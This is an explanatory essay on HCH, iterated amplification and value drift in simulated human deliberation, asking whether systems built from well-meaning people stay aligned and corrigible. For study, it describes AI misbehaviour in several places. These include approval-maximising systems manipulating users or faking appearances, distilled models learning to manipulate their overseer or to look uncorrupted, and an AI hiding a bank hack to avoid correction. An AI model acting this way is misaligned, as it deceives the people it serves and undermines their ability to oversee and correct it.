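# Value drift in long chains of simulated or amplified human deliberation

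## What are HCH and other forms of simulated human deliberation?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In it, a person answers a question with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Several alignment proposals treat the answer at the top of this tree of copies as a definition of what the person would conclude after thinking very long and carefully. Other proposals replace the tree with one person, or a relay of people, thinking for an extremely long time.

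All of these proposals assume that the deliberation keeps the values of the people it starts from, but it might not. Small errors could accumulate, a habit of thought could reinforce itself, or people could be persuaded by a wrong argument. Value drift is a change in the values guiding a deliberation that the original people would not endorse if they understood how it came about. How much drift can occur depends partly on how the deliberation is structured.

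### A tree of copies

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano first posted his definition of HCH on 29 January 2016, and it appears in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. The imitated Hugh therefore has the machine too, and can use it to consult another imitated Hugh, who can do the same.

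Suppose Hugh's mother is eighty-one and has had two falls, and Hugh has one day to work out whether she should move in with his family. He writes four sub-questions: how much care she will probably need over the next five years, what each arrangement would cost, what she wants, and how the move would change life for his children. Four copies of Hugh receive one question each. Every copy has Hugh's memories and opinions, but knows only what he wrote down about how he is approaching the problem today. The copy with the cost question finds it too big and splits it into the price of converting the downstairs room, the fees at a care home, and the pay the household would lose if somebody cut their hours. The copies who get these smaller questions can answer them without consulting anyone else.

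The copies then pass their answers back up. The cost copy receives three rough figures and writes a paragraph saying that converting the room works out cheaper after about two years, with a wide margin of error. Hugh reads that paragraph and three others like it, then decides. He sees the three figures only if the cost copy chose to include them.

Hugh's values enter this process at every level. The copy assigned to costs had to decide alone whether his wife's exhaustion counts as one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives a larger example, a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. It divides the comparison into usefulness, cost and possible risks, and divides each of those further. The cost branch includes the question of how to trade immediate costs against distant ones, and part of answering that is "Evaluate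 our intrinsic time preferences." This step, three levels down in what looks like an accounting exercise, is an ethical question about how much the future matters.

Readers of Christiano's post asked how such a process ever ends. If Hugh hands each question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and nobody does any work. A commenter called Vaniver proposed the policy used in the example above, in which each person answers what they can, splits what they can't, and reports back if they are stuck. Christiano concedes that if nothing forces the questions to get smaller, the definition no longer picks out a single way of answering. Finite versions avoid the problem by limiting the tree's depth, which is the number of levels of consultation, and its branching factor, which is the number of copies each person may consult.

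### Strong HCH

In the original version, a copy takes a question, returns an answer and stops running. This makes some easy tasks impossible, such as sorting a list of a million items, because the whole list would have to fit into a question that one person can read in a day. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how to break thinking into small pieces, describes two additions that remove this limit.

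One addition is the pointer, a reference to a piece of data. Hugh can ask for a summary of a book by sending a pointer to the book. The copy who receives it can read a few sentences of the book or pass the pointer on unopened. Ought notes that with pointers and sub-questions, the system can in principle carry out any computation. The other addition is dialogue. Hugh can send a follow-up message to a copy he has consulted, and he can give other copies a reference to that copy so they can question it too. Strong HCH is the version that allows extended dialogues and references to other copies.

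As a result, the name "HCH" is ambiguous. Zhu (2018) writes in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* that most people use it to mean the original, weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one. The difference matters considerably for value drift. In the weak version, a copy sees only one question and the answers to its own sub-questions. In the strong version, two copies can talk for a thousand rounds, and a message can reach parts of the tree that its writer doesn't know about. Strong HCH can do more, but it also gives bad ideas more ways to spread.

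### Approximating the tree with trained models

Nobody can run HCH itself, since it calls for perfect simulations of a person and, in the ideal case, infinitely many of them. Iterated amplification and distillation is a training method that aims at the same answers by cheaper means. Christiano and colleagues begin with a human expert H and an untrained model X. Amplification combines the two into a slower but more capable system: H receives a question, puts sub-questions to several copies of X, and composes an answer from what comes back. They write the combined system as Amplify^H(X). Distillation then trains a single fast model to give, directly, the answers that the combined system gives. Written as a sequence of rounds, the method is

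X_{n+1} = Distill(Amplify^H(X_n)).

At first X's answers are noise, so H ignores them, and X learns to copy what H can answer unaided. In the next round H can take slightly harder questions, because X now handles the pieces. Each round in effect adds one level to the tree, although the trainers only run a single level, made up of a person (or a model of that person) and some copies of X. If everything works, the final model approximates what the paper calls an "exponentially large team of copies of H". *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself. The program used its quick guesses about good moves inside a slow search, trained the guesses to match what the search found, and repeated the cycle.

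According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the method requires that a person can split a task into clear smaller parts and can do the smallest parts, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The first experiments tested neither ability. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, and they needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples. These results are decent evidence that the training loop can be stable, but they are not evidence about values, because the problems had right answers and no person was involved whose values could drift.

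A trained model also differs from the tree it approximates, because training keeps only the answers and discards the tree of sub-questions. The model may therefore reach those answers in a quite different way. For a prediction algorithm P, Christiano defines HCHᴾ as "P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ". This differs from P's prediction of HCH and is usually a worse predictor, because the imagined human consults P's imperfect predictions instead of real copies. Values could therefore be lost in the deliberation itself, even with perfect copies, or in the training that imitates it, and fixing one problem may not help with the other.

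### One long line of thought

Deliberation can also be sequential. One simulated person thinks about the question for a very long time, as in a 2012 proposal by Christiano, or a relay of people works on it in short shifts. Ought describes a relay in which each worker has 15 minutes to read the question and the previous worker's partial answer, improve on it, and leave notes for the next. With three workers the procedure is H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))), where x is the question, the number is how many shifts are still to come, and the innermost worker goes first. Workers learn about earlier progress only through notes, which must be short enough to read in the time available. A tree can imitate a relay if Hugh does a day's work, writes up his progress, and asks a single copy to continue. Zhu accordingly describes HCH as an attempt to capture what a person would think about a topic given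 an arbitrarily long time.

### Why imitate a person?

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person wants, and first reactions are a poor guide on hard questions. People would like the system to follow the judgment they would reach after having time to consider everything. HCH gives that idea an exact definition. Christiano called it the best way available, for the time being, to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an alternative text of the same post, calls HCH "a pretty problematic model" with few rivals.

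A second motive comes from the difficulty of training a powerful system to behave well. The obvious method is to reward the system when people approve of the results, but approval is only a proxy for what people want, and a capable system can raise its score by other means. Christiano and colleagues note that a system that maximises user satisfaction may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Cotra points out that even a measure that is almost right can be disastrous when a system maximises it.

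Imitation doesn't involve maximising a score of that kind. A system that copies Hugh perfectly will not manipulate him unless Hugh would, but it also can't do anything Hugh can't, so it gains safety by giving up ability. HCH is a way around this trade-off. Each copy stays within the range of ordinary human behaviour, and the extra ability comes from using a great many copies.

The argument that copying a person is safe holds for exact imitation, but real systems will not be exact. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* raises the case of a system that is good enough at some things to manipulate its user but still too weak to imitate them. Some versions of the scheme also don't rely on imitation. In max-HCH, one of Christiano's variants, a system maximises the evaluation that an assisted human gives it, so it again depends on approval. Zhu likewise relies mostly on training by reward, with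 an overseer who inspects the system's reasoning, and treats imitation mainly as a way to get started. For those versions, the safety of copying a person is at most a partial argument.

### How big is the tree?

In the discussion under the post, a reader called cousin_it asked what HCH could do with limited resources, and suggested some numbers: one day of thought per person, ten queries each, ten levels in all. The top level has one person, the next has ten, the next a hundred. For branching factor b and depth d the total is

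1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1) = (b^d − 1)/(b − 1),

which for b = 10 and d = 10 gives 1,111,111,111 people. At a day each, that is about three million years of thought. Nine tenths of these people sit on the bottom level and consult nobody. Yet an answer written on the bottom level reaches the top through only ten people, counting the one who wrote it and the one who finally reads it.

Christiano guessed that a tree of this size, with pointers, is roughly enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it, who was less optimistic, replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. Each person in the tree gets only one day, so the tree as a whole would have to hold an understanding that none of its members has time to acquire.

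The same quantity of thought can take very different shapes:

| Branching factor | Levels | Person-days of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a relay) | 1,111,111,111 | 1,111,111,111 |
| 2 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,111,111,111 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1,001,001,001 |

Size and depth threaten values in different ways. A large tree gives rare events many chances to happen. If one working day in a million goes badly wrong because a question badly distorts a copy's thinking, a tree of 1.1 billion days will contain about 1,100 such days. That count changes little whether the tree has four levels or thirty. The harm then depends on whether the people above notice. Zhu mentions a "weirdly compelling argument" as one input that might distort the thinking of a whole group of well-meaning agents.

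A deeper tree has more hand-offs. Each person passes on a question in fewer words than they would need to explain why they are asking it, and each answer comes back as a summary of summaries. Zhu accepts that, by default, a helper at the end of a hundred delegations would be working from a badly distorted version of what the person at the top cares about. HCH has some protection that a chain of command lacks, since every copy starts the day with Hugh's own values and only the instructions can get garbled. Depth also doesn't strictly limit how far an idea can travel. Hugh may read his first answer before he writes his second question, so an idea from the bottom of one branch can reach the top and then go down another, passing through many more people than the ten-person limit on an answer's direct path up.

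Christiano wrote that it is "unclear whether the system continues to reflect the human's judgment" in the trained variants, and saw a tension between preserving that judgment and making the system capable. If Hugh refuses to act on any argument he can't check in an afternoon, he will probably get answers that serve his interests, but he will learn less from them. If he trusts more, he gains ability but takes more risk. Christiano left open whether a prudent person can have a system that is both capable and faithful to their judgment. The post proposes to judge how well the trained variants match the person's enlightened judgment by asking HCH itself. This works only if the ideal tree has kept the person's values, because a model that faithfully imitates a drifted tree will also pass the test.

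## What separates value drift from learning?

Suppose Hugh asks his tree of copies how to divide his savings in his will. He starts out caring about his children, a promise he made to a friend, fairness, and how happy people are in general. The copies answer that only total happiness matters, so he should leave the money wherever it adds most to that total, regardless of who benefits or what he promised.

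That is a large change, but it doesn't yet show that anything went wrong. Anyone who runs three million years of thought wants it to be able to change their initial opinion. Whether Hugh's copies learned something or their values drifted depends on how they reached their new view.

### Four routes to one answer

Perhaps a copy near the bottom of the tree got a fact wrong. He reported that people mind a broken promise only if they find out about it, but the surveys he relied on found the opposite. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, gives a simple example of such a mistake. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's values are fine, and he only needs to know which box holds the diamond.

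Or perhaps a copy failed at his task. He had one day to work out how much a promise should weigh against happiness, ran out of time, and wrote that he had found no workable rule. The copy above him took this to mean that promises weigh nothing, even though both copies still cared about promises as much as Hugh does.

Hugh's values may also have changed for reasons he would welcome. For example, a copy might ask why Hugh gives so little weight to strangers, and find that he had mostly never pictured them. Hugh then reads the exchange, recognises himself and agrees. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but says he is protecting other people. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified at his earlier self, so he would be glad to lose the wish.

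In a worse version, some copies began to call promises "sentimental". None of them gave a reason, but the word spread through their summaries until any copy who mentioned a promise felt foolish. When Hugh reads the record, he sees that the copies changed their view out of embarrassment rather than because of an argument, and he wants his old view back. This is value drift, because Hugh rejects the change once he understands how it came about. The definition depends on how a conclusion was reached, so the same sentence in Hugh's will could be the result of drift or learning.

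One of these cases can turn into another. The misread note about promises starts as a failure of ability, but if a thousand later copies build on it and stop noticing promises, it has become a change of values. There is also no separate record of the original values to check against, because people's values are mixed up with their beliefs, habits and ways of reasoning. *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, imagines a robot with the goal "maximize paperclips" written in one place in its program. Anyone could test that robot for drift by reading its goal before and after, but any test for drift in people has to be indirect.

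### Would Hugh accept the change?

The definition suggests testing for endorsement by showing Hugh how the change came about and asking whether he accepts it. But Hugh can't read three million years of thought, so somebody has to summarise it for him, and only the copies who produced it have enough time. If they have all come to find promises sentimental, their summary will make dropping promises look like common sense.

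Christiano's idea of using HCH as the judge is circular for the same reason. In the discussion under his post, cousin_it described an extreme case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. A tree that had settled on this answer would approve of it at every level. Christiano replied that if a bad solution exists, someone has to do the work of ruling it out.

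Carlsmith's essay asks who else could be the judge. Its target is the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of them would value, and it considers three ways to choose the idealization:

- The procedure could be one that seems right on its own merits, such as giving the person full information. But a Hugh who knew every fact about his friend and his money would still have to decide how much a promise weighs.
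- The person's present attitudes could decide. These may conflict with each other, and this option also treats them as beyond error. Hugh might reject a good change out of stubbornness.
- The improved person could decide, but then almost any process passes. Someone who has been brainwashed into caring only about paperclips can look back on it as the day they saw the light.

Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a novel that turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist may call it brainwashing before reading it, and would call it insight afterward. The definition of value drift uses the person's judgment from before the change. The drawback is that to understand how a change came about, Hugh may have to follow the argument that caused it, which could then change his values too.

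Hugh can reduce that risk by examining how his copies were persuaded rather than the argument itself. Carlsmith, crediting a discussion with Carl Shulman, suggests that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. If calling something "sentimental" can make Hugh's copies give up fairness, family and happiness with equal ease, the word isn't a reason against any of them. This check is useful but incomplete. People would have become attached to a different home town if they had grown up there, but few think this discredits the attachment they have. Some manipulative messages might also pass the check because they work only with specific content.

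Another option is to approve the deliberation in small steps, with each version of Hugh checking the next. Each approval is then easy to give, but even if every day's Hugh accepts the next day's, the first Hugh may be appalled by the one a thousand days later. Carlsmith adds that each check could contain a mistake, so it is hard to say why the checking should stop at any particular point.

Endorsement also gets harder to test as the conclusion gets stranger. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to describe how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps that led to it were. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once somebody explained. At medium distance, he would need a long education before the conclusion seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, he would find it "blankly incomprehensible". Hugh's conclusion about total happiness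 is probably at medium distance. Carlsmith describes a much more distant case, in which a version of himself has a brain the size of a galaxy and an ideal world of tiny flowing mirrors that compute something no human has a concept for. This "galaxy Joe" insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts there is a fact, relative to the present Joe, about whether galaxy Joe is right.

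Yudkowsky responds to distance by trusting warnings more than instructions. If our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now follow, that is a decent reason not to destroy existing cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. Heeding a warning is less risky because it rules out only one option, whereas following an instruction means relying entirely on one. Hugh could therefore reasonably delay signing his will because his tree objects to it, and still refuse to sign the will his tree proposes.

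### Do other runs reach the same place?

Hugh could run the tree a hundred times, varying the order in which his copies read things, the wording of the first question and any random choices. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where an extrapolated wish becomes unpredictable or random. Spread is low if ninety-five runs end at total happiness. If only forty do, and the others end at family, promises or nothing definite, then what Hugh "would conclude" depends partly on these accidental differences between runs.

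Carlsmith thinks idealized selves could diverge even if they all eventually learn the same things, since the order in which they learn them might matter. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. People who start together are still close after ten metres, but may not be after a hundred miles. If two people walk in straight lines one degree apart, they are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. Agreement between short runs of deliberation is therefore weak evidence that long runs will agree.

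The runs may also agree only in words. Forethought points out that two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want the greatest total happiness, still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. Ninety-five of Hugh's trees might write the same sentence, but some might be picturing calm and healthy families and others a vast number of simple minds in constant bliss. Hugh should compare both the principles the trees state and what they would do with his money.

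Sometimes the runs disagree because Hugh's own values conflicted before they started. Yudkowsky calls this kind of self-contradiction "muddle". His example is a person who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. Hugh may be unhappy with any rule that lets him break promises, and equally unhappy with a set of values that he can't make consistent. A theory on which only total happiness matters removes the conflict by dropping his objection to breaking promises. Carlsmith asks why consistency should eliminate other values, when it could count as one value among many. Hugh may endorse the change if he cares a lot about consistency, but if he was content to live with the conflict, his tree has removed something he wanted to keep.

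Disagreement between runs isn't always a fault, then, and it doesn't reveal which runs drifted. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, Yudkowsky would have an AI act only where extrapolated wishes agree. People would presumably agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, while the AI can leave choices such as pizza toppings to each person. Yudkowsky suspects that a method is flawed if it finds no agreement even about the paperclips.

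Agreement between runs is a less reliable sign than it looks, because every run starts from the same Hugh. If he is easily embarrassed about being sentimental, so is every copy of him in all hundred trees. If ninety-five runs would agree when the argument for total happiness was sound, and ninety-five would also agree when it persuaded them only because of this weakness, then seeing ninety-five agree gives Hugh no evidence either way. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea that takes hold of every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it, and is still in some sense wrong. More reruns would not expose such an idea, because every run would come to accept it.

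### Could Hugh have seen it coming?

A weakness that affects every run may still be one that Hugh can foresee. This matters because of a rule in probability theory, which Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* writes as

P(H) = P(H|E) P(E) + P(H|not E) P(not E).

H is a claim, E is something the reasoner might discover, and P(H|E) is how confident the reasoner will be in H after discovering E. Confidence may go up or down, but the average of the possible later levels of confidence, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal the present level.

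Suppose Hugh is 20 per cent confident that only total happiness matters. He thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that his copies will find a good answer to his main objection, which would raise his confidence to 50 per cent. Otherwise, it would fall to 10 per cent. His expected later confidence is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. This equals his current confidence, so his estimates are consistent.

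Now suppose Hugh has watched fifty people much like himself consult their trees, and nearly all of them came out about 90 per cent confident, so he expects the same to happen to him. If he thinks good arguments moved them, he should go to roughly 90 per cent now, without consulting his own tree. If he stays at 20 per cent, he must think that something besides good arguments is at work. The mismatch shows that either his present opinion or the tree is at fault, but not which.

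Reflection is the principle that a person's present confidence should match their expected future confidence. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases in which following it would be foolish. Someone who is about to take a drug that makes people 99 per cent sure they can fly should not start believing it today. An agnostic may expect to become a theist at a university where all the professors think people may choose their beliefs, but shouldn't count enrolment as evidence that God exists. Van Fraassen (1995), who proposed the principle, observes that many of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens. Briggs concludes that people should follow Reflection only if they are certain that they will receive true evidence and update on it properly. Hugh doubts that this is true of his tree, so if he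 foresees a shift but declines to make it today, that is a sign that he expects drift.

The test has to use Hugh's own expectations, because a calculus teacher can foresee how a pupil will change their mind even when the pupil's reasoning is faultless. Strictly, the rule concerns new evidence, while a tree with no access to the outside world only works out the consequences of what Hugh already knows. It still seems fair to apply the rule to that kind of thinking, since a person who can tell how a calculation will come out has no reason to wait for the result before changing their mind. The rule is precise enough that departures from it can be measured, as *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) does for language models.

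A process can leave a person's expected confidence unchanged and still not be learning. In *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, Armstrong (2016) describes an AI that learns values by asking people questions and could build a robot that randomly rewires them to answer one way or the other. If Hugh starts out 20 per cent confident about total happiness, and the rewiring has a 20 per cent chance of making him certain of it and otherwise makes him certain of the opposite, his expected confidence is still 20 per cent. Rerunning the process would expose this, because the results would vary. Armstrong's other robot works out what people were going to answer and rewires them to give the opposite answer. If Hugh thought both answers equally likely, his expected confidence doesn't change. If he would also have given the same answer every time, all the runs agree, and endorsement is the only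 remaining way to detect the rewiring.

The rule fits moral beliefs better than tastes. If Hugh knows that people who move to the coast come to love swimming in cold water, he can move there expecting to love it in five years without loving it now. This isn't a mistake, because a taste isn't an estimate of anything. Armstrong (2014), in *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified*, explains that the rule covers only things that don't depend on the reasoner's own decisions. Suppose a child suspects its parents would forbid it to take a cookie, so it takes one without asking. This may be perfectly rational if the child minds only disobeying an explicit order, but the child is mistaken to treat the wrongness of stealing as something it can control by not asking. Hugh's copies would make the same mistake if they avoided a question about promises because they could guess the answer.

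*No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007) defends a similar rule for desires: rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. *Desire Reflection*, a blog post that discusses the paper, derives a rule for desires from the rule for beliefs by assuming that no "knocks on the head" alter what the person wants. Value drift is such a knock, so for tastes the rule assumes that the drift Hugh wants to detect has not happened.

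### Does it matter whether there are moral facts?

If there are moral facts, "only total happiness matters" is true or false whatever Hugh thinks, and the predictability rule applies to it directly. Agreement also becomes more informative, especially between people who started with different values, since they may have converged because the view is true. Endorsement becomes less informative, because Forethought expects that the correct moral view, if there is one, would strike most people as very weird. Hugh might therefore reject a true conclusion even after seeing exactly how his copies reached it, and the definition would still count the change as value drift. The definition measures faithfulness to Hugh, so someone who wants a tree to discover moral truths may reasonably prefer a different one.

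If there are no moral facts, agreement shows only whether Hugh's starting values settle the question. Predictability is no longer required of his moral opinions but is, as Armstrong puts it, something to aim for when designing a system. Telling drift from learning then depends mostly on endorsement, which raises the earlier problem of choosing a judge. Forethought doubts that different people would converge through reflection in this case, because they would also differ over which arguments should persuade them and how far they are willing to move from their initial views.

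Carlsmith responds by giving up the idea that any idealized self has final authority. Idealized selves may still agree on a good deal, including that some ways of living are clearly bad. Where they disagree, he treats them as advisers, and the actual person has to choose between them. This is a reasonable way for Hugh to use his trees, but it gives HCH a smaller role than Christiano proposed, because Hugh must choose which tree to believe using the judgment he had before he consulted any of them.

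## Does a system built from well-meaning people share their values?

Hugh means well, and so does every copy of him, so it seems natural to expect that a tree of copies will mean well too. The usual argument for this is an induction: it establishes a claim for the simplest case, then shows that the claim carries over from each case to the next. A system is aligned with a person, roughly, if it is trying to do what that person wants. For a tree of limited depth, the argument runs:

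1. A copy who consults nobody is aligned with Hugh.
2. If the copies on one level are aligned with Hugh, along with everyone below them, then adding a copy who consults them gives a larger system that is also aligned.
3. Therefore the whole tree is aligned, however many levels it has.

The argument for the trained version has the same structure: the starting model X_0 is aligned, each round of amplification and distillation turns an aligned X_n into an aligned X_{n+1}, so the final model is aligned. Even if distillation works perfectly, the argument holds only if amplification also preserves alignment.

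The argument is logically valid, and critics mostly accept its starting point. Yudkowsky rejected the argument in 2018, but he was willing to call some people, including Christiano, reasonably aligned, and he agreed that an exact imitation of such a person would be too. The dispute is about whether a system that combines such people would also be aligned.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who speaks only English, sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The rules are so good that people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that following rules isn't the same as understanding. Yudkowsky instead supposes that the room as a whole does understand Chinese, although the person in it doesn't. If the room then orders dinner in Chinese, the order won't reflect that person's taste in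 food.

According to Yudkowsky, Christiano once described a system of people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, though none of them understands the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The workers may all be kind, and free to break the rules when their conscience tells them to, but they can't use that kindness or freedom to steer the system if they don't know what it is doing.

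Yudkowsky imagines a worker who arrives knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, when a fresh copy takes over. A system of such workers has to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. The Hessian is a table that records how the slope of the network's error changes as its adjustable numbers change. With a million of those numbers, the table has a trillion entries, so the method calculates the table's effect in one direction at a time without writing the table down. A worker could get some feel for a changing slope by thinking about acceleration. Yudkowsky doubts that any such comparison would explain the whole method well enough for someone to design with it, and thinks someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with one.

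cousin_it's objection that a day is too short to learn calculus was about what a tree can do, but it also raises a problem about values. If the workers can't understand a method like calculus, the system may never invent it. Or the system may invent it by running a procedure that none of them can follow, in which case none of them can tell whether the system is using the method for good or bad ends.

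Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but argued that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, such as a search for whatever scores well on a measure that differs from what people want. The plan is therefore to start with weak reasoners that do no harmful searching, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such a search, and repeat.

People can easily start a harmful search by accident. Suppose Hugh wants his sister to share the cost of their mother's care. He has a thousand copies of himself each draft a letter to her and a thousand more estimate how likely she is to agree after reading each one, then sends the letter with the highest estimate. No copy sets out to manipulate her, but if one draft plays on her guilt about living abroad, it will probably win. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) offered $10,000 for the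 best evidence that the approach was doomed. One of the winners, a reader called eric_langlois, warned that it is tempting to repeatedly ask what an action would lead to and how good that would be, and that this search fails if people misjudge some of the outcomes.

The same reader argued that limiting what each worker sees doesn't limit what the whole system can compute. A suitable input could therefore get a tree of workers to run a harmful program while each worker handled only innocent-looking fragments.

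Christiano accepted that aligned people can carry out misaligned optimization. He thought the disagreement was about whether thinking can be decomposed, so that people can make a system more capable by splitting up its work without starting a harmful search. He hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which the two sides expected different results. His reply gives Yudkowsky what he had asked for, a narrower assumption than "aligned parts make an aligned whole". But the new assumption is about how the copies of Hugh work together, and Hugh's good intentions do little to guarantee it.

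### Aligned for which tasks?

It is also unclear what "preserving alignment" means if, as Armstrong (2018) argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, almost every system is aligned only for certain tasks and a certain level of power. For example, a spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can't affect who sends or receives messages. Armstrong includes people in this claim, since in many circumstances someone can get them to act against their own interests.

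Let T_n be the tasks that the model X_n takes on, and let P_n be the set of policies it can choose among, as a rough measure of its power. Armstrong accepts that some procedure could probably guarantee this:

If X_n is aligned on T_n using P_n, then X_{n+1} is aligned on T_n using P_n.

But the induction requires X_{n+1} to be aligned on T_{n+1} using P_{n+1}, which means bigger tasks and more options. Hugh may be a fair judge of where his mother should live, but that is little evidence of how he would run the care of every elderly person in the country if he had the power to move them. A commenter on a later post by Armstrong imagined an AI whose energy use starts at one watt and grows tenfold with each round of improvement. Nobody would object to the first few rounds, but after ten the AI uses ten gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors produce.

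Small tasks cause trouble as well, because a helper often can't tell whether a task is harmless without knowing its context. Armstrong imagines an AI that is driving a virtuous person to an important meeting and has to decide whether it may run over a pigeon. The answer depends partly on whether this is a common pigeon in an overcrowded city or the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every helper the full context would defeat the purpose of delegating. The alternative, writing instructions that cover every trade-off in advance, is about as hard as solving alignment outright. Hugh's copies are better placed than the driving AI because they bring his judgment to every task, but they can still lack context, as the copy working on costs did.

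### Who writes the summaries?

Hugh, at the top of a large system, relies on helpers to summarise the facts and predict the result of each option. Armstrong compares him to a king with all-seeing ministers. The helpers could push him towards almost any decision by choosing their words. He has no defence if they agree to lie to him. Even without lies or agreement, a shared bias and the ability to sway him are enough, and copies of one person share all their biases.

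Honest summaries don't solve this, because a summary can mislead while containing only true statements. One copy writes that the care home has a nurse on site and company at every meal. Another writes that a third of the residents move out within a year, and that Hugh's mother has asked twice not to go there. Both are accurate, but Hugh might well decide differently depending on which he reads. Armstrong suspects that there may be no neutral summary, since any summary could change what Hugh prefers. Hugh would settle conflicts between his preferences more or less at random as he went along, and a value could disappear simply because he didn't think of it when he made the key choice.

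Training could turn a slight tendency to sway Hugh into a skill. Suppose he runs several models at once and stops as soon as one produces a plan he likes. Distillation then favours whichever model reaches an acceptable plan fastest, and Armstrong guesses that after a few more rounds the models would be extremely good at manipulating him. Checking for corrupted models similarly favours those that look uncorrupted.

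The people in the system may also start manipulating one another with good intentions. Hugh, for example, might trust himself at his own level but doubt that the people higher up will handle their greater power well. Because he fears value drift, he might ask his helpers for wording that steers those people in what he believes is the right direction. Distillation would then teach the next model to manipulate the people it works for.

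Armstrong describes the method as a random walk through the space of possible minds, in which each step passes an imperfect local test and nobody has specified the destination. The examples suggest something worse than a random walk, because random steps would sometimes cancel out, whereas selecting for Hugh's approval pushes in the same direction every round.

### Passing on corrigibility

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about alignment, pointed out in a comment on Armstrong's post that the criticism had missed a central part of Christiano's idea. The helpers need corrigibility, a disposition to help the people in charge, keep them informed and leave them able to correct the system, but they don't need to have all of Hugh's values.

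Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, explains why corrigibility should survive being passed on better than a set of values does. An agent that has inherited a slightly wrong version of a person's values will want its successors to have the same wrong version, so the error persists and may grow. A corrigible agent with the same error wants its successors to have the person's actual values, because it knows the person would prefer the error to shrink. Christiano compares passing on corrigibility to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small slips do no lasting harm.

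The post applies this to amplification. As people combine copies into larger systems, the values of the whole may drift, but the system will keep trying to correct the drift unless the drift becomes large enough to destroy corrigibility. So the induction only requires showing that a corrigible X_n leads to a corrigible X_{n+1}. Christiano also expected corrigibility to be fairly easy to learn, since predicting that Hugh wouldn't want to be misled takes less skill than working out how to mislead him.

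Corrigibility would also help with the summaries. A corrigible copy working on costs would write that he had left out Hugh's wife's exhaustion, that including it might reverse the result, and that Hugh should decide whether it counts.

Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, nevertheless doubts that people can apply this disposition when they see only small pieces of a task. Translators draw on knowledge that they can't put into words and can use only when they see a whole sentence, so much of it is lost if twenty people get one word each. Dai argues that helping someone while leaving them in control is similar. Helpers have to form a picture of the user, work out what the request means, and weigh it against the user's morals and need for control, and people do most of this without knowing how. Helpers who see only small pieces will take requests too literally and miss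 ambiguity. Larger pieces can help, but they also give a harmful input more room to corrupt the helpers' judgment, which was a reason for using small pieces.

In the discussion below the post, Christiano distinguished incorrigibility from mere mistakes. Suppose an AI assigned to make Hugh money hacks into a bank, not knowing that he would think this wrong. Christiano counts that as a failure of competence, but the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack so that Hugh wouldn't correct it. Copies still have to bring the right attitude to every question they ask. To make the user some toast, a copy should ask a helper for the fastest way that is also corrigible, or for the pros and cons along with the method, rather than just for the fastest way. Christiano expected that a tree that worked this way would have to be bigger to perform equally well.

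Christiano also conceded that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", and that the inductive argument for amplification "isn't trivial". He added that even if the system stayed corrigible as it became more competent, people might not be able to avoid value drift while they deliberate. This last concession matters most for HCH. A corrigible tree keeps Hugh in charge, but his views can drift as he reads what the copies send him, and the tree will keep helping him however those views change. *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) adds that, except in a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires working out what human values are, especially when a system's decisions are powerful and long-term.

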